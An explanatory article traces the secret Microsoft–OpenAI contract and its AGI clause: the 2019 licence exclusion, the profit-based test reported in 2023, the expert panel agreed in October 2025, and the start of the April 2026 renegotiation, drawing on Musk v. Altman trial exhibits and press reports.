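# The secrecy of the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement and its AGI clause

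## The 2019 agreement and its exclusion of AGI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and received a licence to use OpenAI's models, code and methods. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This exclusion, usually known as the AGI clause, remained in the agreement in changing forms until April 2026. The companies acknowledged that the clause existed, but for almost seven years they did not publish the contract that contained it.

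Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Under the clause, a decision that a new model counted as AGI would have shut Microsoft out of the most valuable technology its money had helped to build. The clause also mattered to OpenAI's purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifying that at the founding "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He was talking about Elon Musk, a co-founder who had wanted more control, but the same worry applies to an investor with a standing right to every future system.

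### A nonprofit, a capped company and an investor

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. Its leaders wanted far more computing power than donors would pay for, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and announced it in March 2019. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the new company in August 2018. The term sheet, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), warned investors that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and not to them, that the company might never make a profit, and that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also warned that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

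Investors could still earn a return, up to a limit known as the profit cap. The Verge reported in July 2019 that the cap was 100 times the sum invested. At that multiple, Microsoft could have earned $100 billion on its $1 billion, although The Verge added that the exact terms with Microsoft were unclear. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that the nonprofit held a "residual interest" in OpenAI LP.

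In an email of 14 July 2019, which GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from any capped return.

The AGI clause mattered largely because the profit cap limited what Microsoft could earn as an investor in OpenAI but not what it could earn by selling OpenAI's technology to its own customers. The exclusion of AGI from the licence was the part of the 2019 deal most likely to stop the gains from AGI flowing to Microsoft.

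Later agreements also had a revenue share, under which one company pays the other a fixed percentage of its sales whether or not it makes a profit. By April 2026 OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). GeekWire describes a simpler exchange in 2019, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence.

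### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI (2019) announced the deal on 22 July in a post by its co-founder Greg Brockman. He explained that OpenAI needed a lot of capital but that building a product would pull it away from research, so it intended "to license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. That phrase was all the public first saw of the AGI clause. Brockman did not say who would decide when a technology no longer counted as "pre-AGI", or how.

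Brockman did describe AGI, but differently from the charter. He said an AGI could match the world's leading experts in a given subject, and could do so in more subjects than any one person does. A machine that did the routine work of most offices, shops and warehouses better than the people now doing it might meet the charter's definition without being a world expert in anything. Brockman's description might fit a system that had the combined research abilities of several great scientists but was useless for most paid work. Readers in 2019 could not tell which of the two definitions the contract used.

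OpenAI later said more on a page of its website headed "Our structure". Two articles from November 2023 preserve the wording: CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* and Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). According to the page, the nonprofit's board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI. The page then repeated the charter's definition almost word for word and stated that such a system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", because those terms applied only to pre-AGI technology. (IP here means intellectual property.)

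OpenAI had posted that wording by November 2023, and possibly earlier. By then Microsoft had made two further investments, one of up to $2 billion in March 2021, which was not disclosed until January 2023, and one of $10 billion that month. The page is therefore OpenAI's summary of the arrangement as it stood in 2023, and it may not match the 2019 contract in every respect. OpenAI has since rewritten *Our structure* to describe its 2025 reorganisation.

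Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire also found in the filings, gave it a say in "Major Decisions". OpenAI LP could not restructure, merge, dissolve or pay money out to its partners without the investors' approval. Approval required a majority of the investing partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it held an effective veto. GeekWire's examples of Major Decisions do not include a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI.

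However, Microsoft did have influence over who sat on the board, the one body that could exclude it from AGI. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman. While negotiating his return, he messaged Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, about candidates for a new board. Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". The messages are a partial record, because they come from exhibits that Musk's lawyers picked to support his case, but they show that Microsoft helped screen the candidates.

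### The contract as an exhibit

The 36-page contract became public during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and named Microsoft as a co-defendant. Judging by the order of posts in Lopatto and Field's live coverage, it was released on about 5 or 6 May 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Field, 2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's phrase, changed only from plural to singular.

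Field's report is two sentences long and gives only the page count and the definition. It does not confirm who made the decision under the 2019 text, what standard or evidence was required, what exactly Microsoft kept and lost, whether Microsoft could contest the result, or whether a confidentiality term bound the two companies. According to OpenAI's 2023 page, the board decides and Microsoft loses the AGI system, but the second point is only a partial answer and both are the company's paraphrase. The page's passage on Microsoft contains nothing about a standard of proof, a right of appeal or confidentiality.

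### Did a declaration end Microsoft's rights?

Writers have described the effect of the clause in two incompatible ways. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says that Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms end when the board declares that AGI has appeared. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also says that a declaration would end Microsoft's access. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". On the other reading, a declaration would have excluded the new system from the licence but left Microsoft's existing rights intact.

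OpenAI's own wording favours the second reading. The 2023 page excluded "such a system", meaning the AGI, and described the licences as applying to pre-AGI technology. This wording describes what the licences cover rather than when they expire.

Microsoft licensed the language model GPT-3 in September 2020. The next month, Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". If the board had later declared a newer model to be AGI, Microsoft could probably have kept its copy of GPT-3 and gone on selling products built on it, assuming the licence worked as the page described. Neither the language that OpenAI published nor the definition that Field quotes takes away a right that Microsoft already had, though there could be a termination term elsewhere in the 36 pages.

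The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Models become outdated quickly, so if Microsoft had been left with last year's models while OpenAI sold an AGI, its right to those models would have lost value every month. Some of the confusion probably also comes from reading later terms into the 2019 agreement, since some of Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 version did last only until AGI.

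The narrower reading also leaves unclear what counts as "pre-AGI" technology. Suppose OpenAI builds an AGI and then uses its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper model that falls short of the definition. That model comes after AGI in time but below it in ability, and "pre-AGI" could refer to either. The training methods behind the AGI raise the same problem, because most of them would have existed, and fallen within the licence, before anyone declared AGI. Only the operative terms of the licence could resolve these cases, since the definition does not.

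### The charter's sentence in a contract

A charter can state a purpose in words that people interpret a little differently, but a contract that excludes AGI has to settle whether a particular system qualifies on a particular day. Microsoft and OpenAI would want opposite answers, because OpenAI would not have to share its best system if it counted as AGI. Willison writes that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete".

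In 2024, Musk asked a California court to declare that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI. The definition begins with "highly autonomous", and whether GPT-4 is autonomous depends on whether the "system" is the model alone or includes the software around it. GPT-4 by itself answers a prompt and stops. If a program feeds each answer back to it as the next instruction, it can carry on through a task with many steps, but somebody other than OpenAI may have written that program.

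"Outperforms humans" is no easier to apply. GPT-4 drafts a business letter in seconds at almost no cost, but a careful professional with an hour writes a better one. The definition does not specify how to rank speed, cost and quality, or whether the human in the comparison is a typical worker or a leading specialist.

The biggest problem is the phrase "most economically valuable work", because "most" needs a unit. Suppose an economy has 45 hours of desk work paid at $60 an hour and 55 hours of physical work paid at $30 an hour, and a system outperforms humans at all of the desk work but can do none of the physical work. The system is not AGI if work is measured in hours, because it outperforms humans at only 45% of the total. If work is measured by pay, that share rises to 62% ($2,700 of $4,350), and the system is AGI.

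The going rate for desk work is also likely to fall once a machine does it cheaply. If the rate falls to $20 an hour, desk work makes up $900 of a new total of $2,550, about 35%, and the same system no longer qualifies. A contract could deal with this by fixing a list of occupations and a base year for wages, but the charter's sentence does neither.

GPT-4 does not meet the definition on most sensible readings, since it cannot cook, drive, nurse or build, and people had to check much of what it wrote. But that conclusion depends on readers filling the definition's gaps with reasonable assumptions. For a much stronger system that worked only through a computer, whether work was measured by hours or by pay could decide if the system counted as AGI, and each company would have had good arguments for the measure that suited it. If the 2019 contract left the decision to OpenAI's board, as the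 later web page suggests, the board's view would have mattered more than the definition. The companies seem to have seen the problem, because in 2023 they reportedly added a second test based on profits.

OpenAI has not always described AGI in the same way. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described it to the court as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", which omits autonomy, economic value and the word "most". A loose description in the opening of a court filing does not amend a contract, but it suggests that OpenAI relied little on the exact wording when precision did not matter.

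### How the text became public

Even people close to OpenAI had trouble finding out what Microsoft was entitled to. In May 2023 Musk, who had co-founded the organisation and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, arranged for his lawyer to review documents at OpenAI's headquarters. He explained in text messages, now trial exhibits, that he wanted to understand Microsoft's rights and feared that it would have "de facto control over AGI". In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but still did not disclose either.

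Musk's lawsuit made the documents public. By early 2026 the court record included Hood's email and the memo on Microsoft's veto. The contract, with its 2019 definition, followed in May, about nine days after the companies announced new terms on 27 April, the day jury selection began. By then the clause was no longer in force, so the definition no longer mattered commercially.

The trial did not test the definition of AGI. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and limited it to whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OPB and The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had waited too long to bring his claims. The definition that came out during the trial had been in the charter on OpenAI's website since before Microsoft signed the agreement.

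## The 2023 terms and the dispute over them

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test to the definition of AGI in their 2019 contract. Most of what is known about the 2023 terms comes from journalists, who relied on unnamed sources and on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI's own web page on the AGI clause did not mention a profit test.

Wired published the fullest account in July 2025, describing two conditions for cutting Microsoft off. OpenAI's board had to find that a system was AGI under the charter's definition, and the system also had to be "sufficient AGI", which depended on the profits it could generate. Microsoft had to agree that the system met the second condition, but could not unreasonably refuse. Wired also reported that the agreement barred Microsoft from building AGI itself.

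That bar made the rest of the clause riskier for Microsoft, which might have lost access to OpenAI's best system while having no right to build a rival. It is unclear whether the bar would have still applied after a declaration of AGI, or at what point work on an ordinary general-purpose model would have violated it. The companies indirectly confirmed the bar in October 2025, when they announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own.

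The Information reported the figure for the profit test in December 2024. In the passage Willison reproduces, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion, according to the investor documents. These documents are better evidence than one person's memory, but they give OpenAI's description of the contract rather than its text.

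### How the profit test would have worked

Some writers thought the test required OpenAI to have already earned the profits. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure was annual and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI had never made a profit. But The Information wrote of the "ability to generate" the money, and Wired's July article also reported that OpenAI only had to show that a system could generate it.

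Suppose OpenAI finishes a new system and forecasts sales of $50 billion a year for ten years, at a 20% profit margin. The total profit would be $100 billion, so the system would meet the threshold before making any sales. If Microsoft's accountants expect a 15% margin, the total falls to $75 billion and the system falls short, even though both companies agree about what it can do.

The period over which profits are counted matters as much as the margin. OpenAI's own forecast gives total profits of $50 billion over five years and $100 billion over ten. But later profits are worth less today, and at a discount rate of 10% the ten-year total is worth about $61 billion. The phrase "total profits" suggests a sum over several years, but the reports specify neither a period nor a discount rate.

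The forecast also depends on whether the system counts as AGI. If it does, Microsoft cannot sell it, and OpenAI gains customers who would have bought it through Microsoft. OpenAI might expect a profit of $100 billion as the only seller and $70 billion in competition with Microsoft. The system would then pass if everyone assumed it was AGI and fail if everyone assumed it was not. The result could also depend on whether the contract counted OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft as a cost. At 20%, OpenAI would owe $100 billion on the $500 billion of sales in the first example.

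The threshold may not have stayed at $100 billion either. Planning documents from early 2023, shown in court during *Musk v. Altman*, set a target of $92 billion for Microsoft's return on its investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* traces the figure to a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from its president, Brad Smith, and reports that the figure was to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

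The two sums are close enough to suggest that $92 billion was Microsoft's share of the $100 billion maximum, though neither outlet makes that connection. If so, and if the 20% increase applied to the profit cap, Microsoft's share alone would have reached about $110 billion in 2025 and $229 billion in 2029. A test defined by the investors' maximum would then have required a larger sum the longer OpenAI waited.

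The profit test makes little sense as a definition of AGI, because a very popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without being anything like AGI, and a real AGI could earn much less if several rivals had one too. As protection for investors, the test makes good sense. OpenAI would have had to show that it could pay Microsoft everything it was owed as an investor before Microsoft lost access to the technology. The test would not have compensated Microsoft for lost Azure sales.

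None of these reports lists the evidence OpenAI would have had to produce. Signed contracts with large customers, several months of sales and audited running costs would probably have counted for more than a forecast. If Microsoft had objected, the dispute would presumably have gone to court, unless the contract named an arbitrator. A judge would have needed to decide only whether a reasonable company could doubt that the system would earn $100 billion.

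That standard would have favoured Microsoft for some years. OpenAI expected revenue of about $4 billion in 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, and a loss of around $5 billion, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*. Microsoft could reasonably have questioned a forecast of $100 billion in profit from such a company. That objection would have been harder to defend once a system had been on sale for a year or two and was making money.

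### Could the board act alone?

Wired contradicted itself on the most important point, which is what it would take to cut Microsoft off from AGI. In June 2025 it reported that a declaration by OpenAI's board would be enough. In the July article, it reported that the board's finding and sufficient AGI were both necessary.

Reports in The Information also differ. In a 2025 article on the negotiations, it wrote that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 and that "the only risk" was a decision by the board that AGI had arrived, which matches Wired's June version. But one of The Information's sources had earlier given a third account, in which Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The Decoder summarised that account in *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

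Under the June version, OpenAI's board could have voted to exclude Microsoft from a new system, and Microsoft would have had to sue to challenge the decision. Under the July version, the same vote would have had no effect until OpenAI had also made a case for $100 billion in profits. If Microsoft was entitled to everything until 2030, a vote before then would have had almost no effect. Whether OpenAI's strongest threat in the 2025 talks was immediate, years away or empty therefore depends on which report was accurate.

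The two Wired articles might both be partly right. The board's finding could have excluded the AGI itself from the licence, while sufficient AGI could have ended other rights, such as exclusivity or the revenue share. Slashdot describes the $100 billion mark as the point at which OpenAI could end "certain Microsoft agreements", which would fit a contract with separate triggers. This reading is a guess, but it would also explain why OpenAI's website mentioned only the board when discussing the exclusion of AGI.

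Microsoft's behaviour is some evidence against the third account. In the 2025 talks, it was willing to hold up OpenAI's restructuring to get the clause removed, and it had much less reason to do that if it was sure of receiving any AGI built before 2030.

The trial exhibits do not appear to resolve the conflict. The contract released in May 2026 is the 2019 agreement, which predates the profit test. The Verge's list of exhibits published up to 1 May includes no 2023 agreement with Microsoft. A catalogue of exhibits on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, includes a joint statement of undisputed facts that covers Microsoft's investments, but its summary of the statement does not mention a test for AGI. The $92 billion memo helps explain the size of the threshold, but not who had to agree that OpenAI had reached it.

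### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk, who was not a party to the agreement, made the first public attempt to use the clause. In his *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco on 29 February, his lawyers asked the court to determine that GPT-4 was AGI and "thereby outside the scope of OpenAI's license to Microsoft". They wanted the same ruling on Q*, a model that OpenAI was reportedly developing, and on other models in progress.

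The complaint cited GPT-4's exam results, including a 90th-percentile score on the Uniform Bar Exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier test. It also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Both arguments are weak under the charter's definition, because an exam tests only part of a lawyer's job and the word "incomplete" is a poor basis for ruling that OpenAI had finished building AGI.

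Musk's argument about the decision-makers was stronger. He accepted that it was up to the board to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, but claimed that the directors who took over after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 knew too little about AI and were too close to Altman and Microsoft. Microsoft had also gained an observer's seat on the board. Since Microsoft benefited as long as the board didn't declare AGI, Musk predicted that the "captured, conflicted, and compliant" board would keep delaying the decision.

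Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". A ruling for Musk would have benefited OpenAI in one way, by freeing GPT-4 from Microsoft's licence. But it would also have let a judge overrule OpenAI's board, and would have set the company against the investor that paid for most of its computing.

Musk's lawyers based their argument on the September 2020 licence, and the profit test did not become public until ten months after they filed. If both conditions applied, as Wired reported in July, a ruling that GPT-4 met the charter's definition would not alone have taken it away from Microsoft. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. His new complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, repeated the claim that OpenAI had reached "the threshold of AGI", but the case went to trial on other grounds.

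### From a safeguard to a bargaining chip

The clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to an October 2024 New York Times report cited by heise online and based on 19 anonymous sources. By December, the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had discussed dropping the clause to attract more investment. Microsoft had reason to be wary of paying for further research if OpenAI could withhold the most valuable result.

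The companies were also negotiating over Microsoft's stake, its exclusive role as cloud provider and its 20% revenue share, because OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a more conventional one. OpenAI could offer to give up the clause in return for better terms on any of these. That was sensible bargaining, but it was hard to reconcile with the idea that the clause protected humanity, since OpenAI would have had no right to trade away such a protection.

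The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and written that he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI", according to emails obtained by GeekWire. By April 2022 Nadella was more anxious. He wrote in an internal email, GeekWire reported from the trial, that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft, which then became the more powerful company.

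Nadella did not express that anxiety to customers. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, he told an interviewer that "we have all the IP rights and all the capability" and that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. In the remark, which Musk quotes in his complaint, Nadella did not mention the one exception, which was that Microsoft had no rights to AGI.

In February 2025 Nadella said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to judge AI by whether it made the world economy grow much faster. His criticism of the vague term was fair, but it also suited Microsoft, which stood to lose if OpenAI's own announcement counted.

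The dispute became public in June 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and Microsoft was withholding it because it wanted the AGI clause removed, according to a report in The Information summarised by The Decoder. There were also rumours that OpenAI might take legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour. Windows Central, again citing The Information, wrote that OpenAI's executives had also discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

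Such an agent would have been a weak case for AGI under the charter's definition, since programming is one occupation, not "most economically valuable work". The case would have been weaker still under a test that required $100 billion in profits and Microsoft's agreement. The threat was worth making only if the board could decide alone, or if Microsoft was unsure that a court would stop the board. Musk had predicted that OpenAI would delay declaring AGI to benefit Microsoft, but OpenAI's executives were now considering an early declaration that would harm Microsoft.

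People familiar with the matter said that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it, according to a press report excerpted by OODA Loop. Each man held the view that helped his company. But if Nadella had been certain that AGI was impossible and that OpenAI could not declare it anyway, the clause would have posed no risk to Microsoft and he could have left it in place, so he was probably more worried about a declaration than about the technology itself.

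The companies said very little about this in public. Their joint statement, which OODA Loop quotes, described "a long-term, productive partnership" and said that talks were continuing. It did not address what the clause meant or whether Microsoft wanted it removed.

### The unreleased paper on levels of AI

Wired's June 2025 article also described "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", a paper by OpenAI staff that set out stages of progress in AI and might have made the definition clearer. The company had debated in late 2024 whether to release it. Wired's sources said the paper's specific statements about future abilities could have complicated a later declaration of AGI.

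If OpenAI had published a five-level scale and placed its best model at the second level, Microsoft could have cited the scale to dispute any declaration of AGI by the board soon afterwards. But if a model had clearly reached the top level, Microsoft would have found it hard to argue that the model wasn't AGI. Without published criteria, the board had more freedom to decide when to declare AGI.

OpenAI told Wired that the levels were an early attempt at classification and that the document was not a scientific research paper. It also denied withholding the work to protect its partnership with Microsoft. Wired's sources were anonymous, and a company can have several reasons for leaving a draft unpublished, so the motive remains uncertain. But OpenAI was negotiating over a clause that depended on the meaning of AGI, which gave it a commercial reason not to publish a more exact definition. The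 companies settled in October 2025 by agreeing that an expert panel would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, without publicly changing the definition.

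## The expert panel of October 2025 and the end of the clause in April 2026

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The joint announcement, posted on both websites (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025), only summarizes the contract, but it was the most detailed account of the AGI clause the companies had given.

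Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI's nonprofit kept control. OpenAI could have lost up to $10 billion if it didn't finish the conversion by New Year's Eve, according to The Verge's analysis *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. That deadline gave Microsoft leverage, and the new AGI terms favored Microsoft much more than the old ones had.

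### What AGI would have changed

Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so Microsoft would no longer have lost access to AGI itself. If OpenAI had built an AGI in 2027, Microsoft could have used it for at least five years.

The guardrails are the only part of the announcement that relates to the clause's reported purpose of stopping Microsoft from misusing AGI. The companies did not explain who would decide which guardrails were appropriate. OpenAI might have kept Microsoft from using an AGI in ways OpenAI thought dangerous if it could set the guardrails itself, but the usual filters on harmful requests would hardly have limited Microsoft.

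Microsoft's rights to research IP, the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies counted models intended only for research or internal use as research IP, but not model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, found the terms unclear and asked whether Microsoft kept rights to the two kinds of material for different periods. It probably did, keeping rights to the methods through 2030 at the latest and to the weights and code until 2032. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, applied the earlier date to the weights and code as well, but the announcement lists these among the rights Microsoft "retains".

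The treatment of internal models could have mattered a great deal, because an AI company might keep its first AGI in-house and use it to design better models. Under the October terms, that AGI would have been research IP, so Microsoft could have lost its rights to it when the panel verified it. Microsoft would have kept its rights to an AGI that OpenAI sold to the public. The summary is unclear on this point, however, because it also excludes model weights from research IP, and an internal model has weights too.

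Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", and so did Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. The companies did not specify whether this meant until OpenAI declared AGI or until the panel verified it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had confirmed it in September, the companies could have disagreed for six months about whether OpenAI was free to sell its API through Amazon.

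The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. At the 20% rate, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $10 billion a year on annual sales of $50 billion, so every six months of deliberation would have been worth $5 billion to Microsoft. The companies added that payments would be "made over a longer period of time", but did not explain whether that meant smaller instalments or a later end date.

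In return, Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the 2023 agreement had reportedly forbidden. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", where compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The thresholds were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Edwards took them to be a minimum that Microsoft's models had to exceed, but a maximum makes much more sense, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to insist that a competitor build only enormous models.

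The companies did not publish the figure, so outsiders could not tell how soon Microsoft would reach the ceiling. If Microsoft quadrupled its compute every year, it would reach a ceiling ten times higher than its largest training run in less than two years. According to the announcement's wording, the ceiling would end when OpenAI declared AGI, before any verification. A premature declaration could therefore have freed Microsoft to build larger models with OpenAI's technology while OpenAI continued to pay the revenue share.

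The other terms did not depend on AGI. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and the licence did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

### A panel without members or rules

The announcement describes the panel's task in one sentence. The companies did not name its members or explain who would choose them, what definition of AGI they would use, what evidence they would see, how long they would have, or whether either company could appeal. OpenAI's 2023 web page had given the job of declaring AGI to the nonprofit's board, but the October announcement refers only to a declaration by "OpenAI".

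A few days later the investor Brad Gerstner interviewed Altman and Nadella on his podcast. In the translated transcript in Sharma's *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues*, Gerstner described the panel as a jury that the two companies would pick together and that would rule fairly quickly. Altman replied that a formal process was necessary and Nadella agreed, but neither corrected Gerstner's description. That is weak evidence of the contract's terms, but joint selection is plausible because neither company would have wanted the other to choose the whole panel.

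If joint selection had no deadline, Microsoft, which benefited from delay, could have held up the panel by rejecting candidates. Contracts with arbitration clauses often solve this problem by letting an outside body appoint an arbitrator when the parties can't agree. It is unknown whether this contract did the same.

It is also unclear what kind of expert the panel needed. Computer scientists and economists could have applied the charter's definition, though they would have had to decide whether to measure "most economically valuable work" by hours or by pay. If the reported profit test was still in force, the panel would have needed accountants. That test probably could not have stayed in its old form. It set the threshold at the most that OpenAI's early investors could earn, and GeekWire reported that the 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Without a maximum, the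 companies would have had to drop the test or replace the threshold with a fixed sum.

The word "verified" could mean two different procedures. The panel might have tested the model and reached its own conclusion, or it might only have checked that OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable. In a borderline case, OpenAI could easily have lost under the stricter procedure and won under the looser one. It is also unknown whether OpenAI could have tried again a month after a refusal.

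TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* welcomed the panel as an outside check and suggested that the deal turned AGI into "a formal, technical milestone", though the companies had published no such milestone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision themselves, without public standards or independent oversight.

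That criticism is fair about the standards but slightly overstates the problem with the decision. The two companies wanted opposite answers, so each had a strong reason to watch the other, and an obviously false declaration would probably have failed. But neither company represented the public. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune what his office had obtained before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring in court, he mentioned charitable assets, safety and OpenAI's staying in California, but not the panel.

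The Decoder also noted that the agreement did not fit OpenAI's own view of AI progress. In March 2025 OpenAI had written that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and that the first AGI would be one in a series of increasingly useful systems. In August Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". If progress is that gradual, there may be no particular model at which AGI arrives, but the panel would still have had to choose one, and billions of dollars a year would have depended on its choice.

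There is no public sign that the companies appointed the panel. They named no members in their joint statement of February 2026 or their announcement that April, and OpenAI is not known to have made a formal declaration of AGI for a panel to verify.

### Altman's remark and the February statement

Altman did come close to declaring AGI informally. In January 2025, after rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he posted, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). But in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an episode of the Big Technology podcast dated 18 December, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, "okay, fine, we built AGIs".

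The full passage, in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, reads much less like an announcement. Altman complained that people had never defined AGI and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or scientist running a very large laboratory than any person, even one with AI's help. He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

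Altman's complaint that "we never defined that" is harder to explain, because the charter and the 2019 contract both contained a definition. He may have meant that nobody had agreed on a definition precise enough to use. If so, he was describing the central weakness of the agreement OpenAI had signed seven weeks earlier.

Altman went further in a Forbes profile in early 2026, claiming that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He now thought AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", a phrase The Verge highlighted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants* reported that Nadella told Forbes he did not think they were anywhere close, and added, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it". This is sensible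 as a view of science but only half right as a description of the contract, since the panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, and the same day it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their agreement still stood. The companies wrote that the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They had published neither, so readers could not tell what had stayed the same. The companies were comparing their position with October 2025, so readers also could not tell whether the definition was still the one from 2019.

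The statement does show that neither company treated Altman's podcast remark as a declaration that had taken effect. Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, and Azure was still the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" API (one that keeps no memory between requests). The revenue share also continued, though under the October terms it would have ended once the panel verified AGI.

### The amendment of April 2026

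The Amazon partnership strained the agreement within weeks. OpenAI planned to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would violate the Azure contract, according to a report in The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the solution in person.

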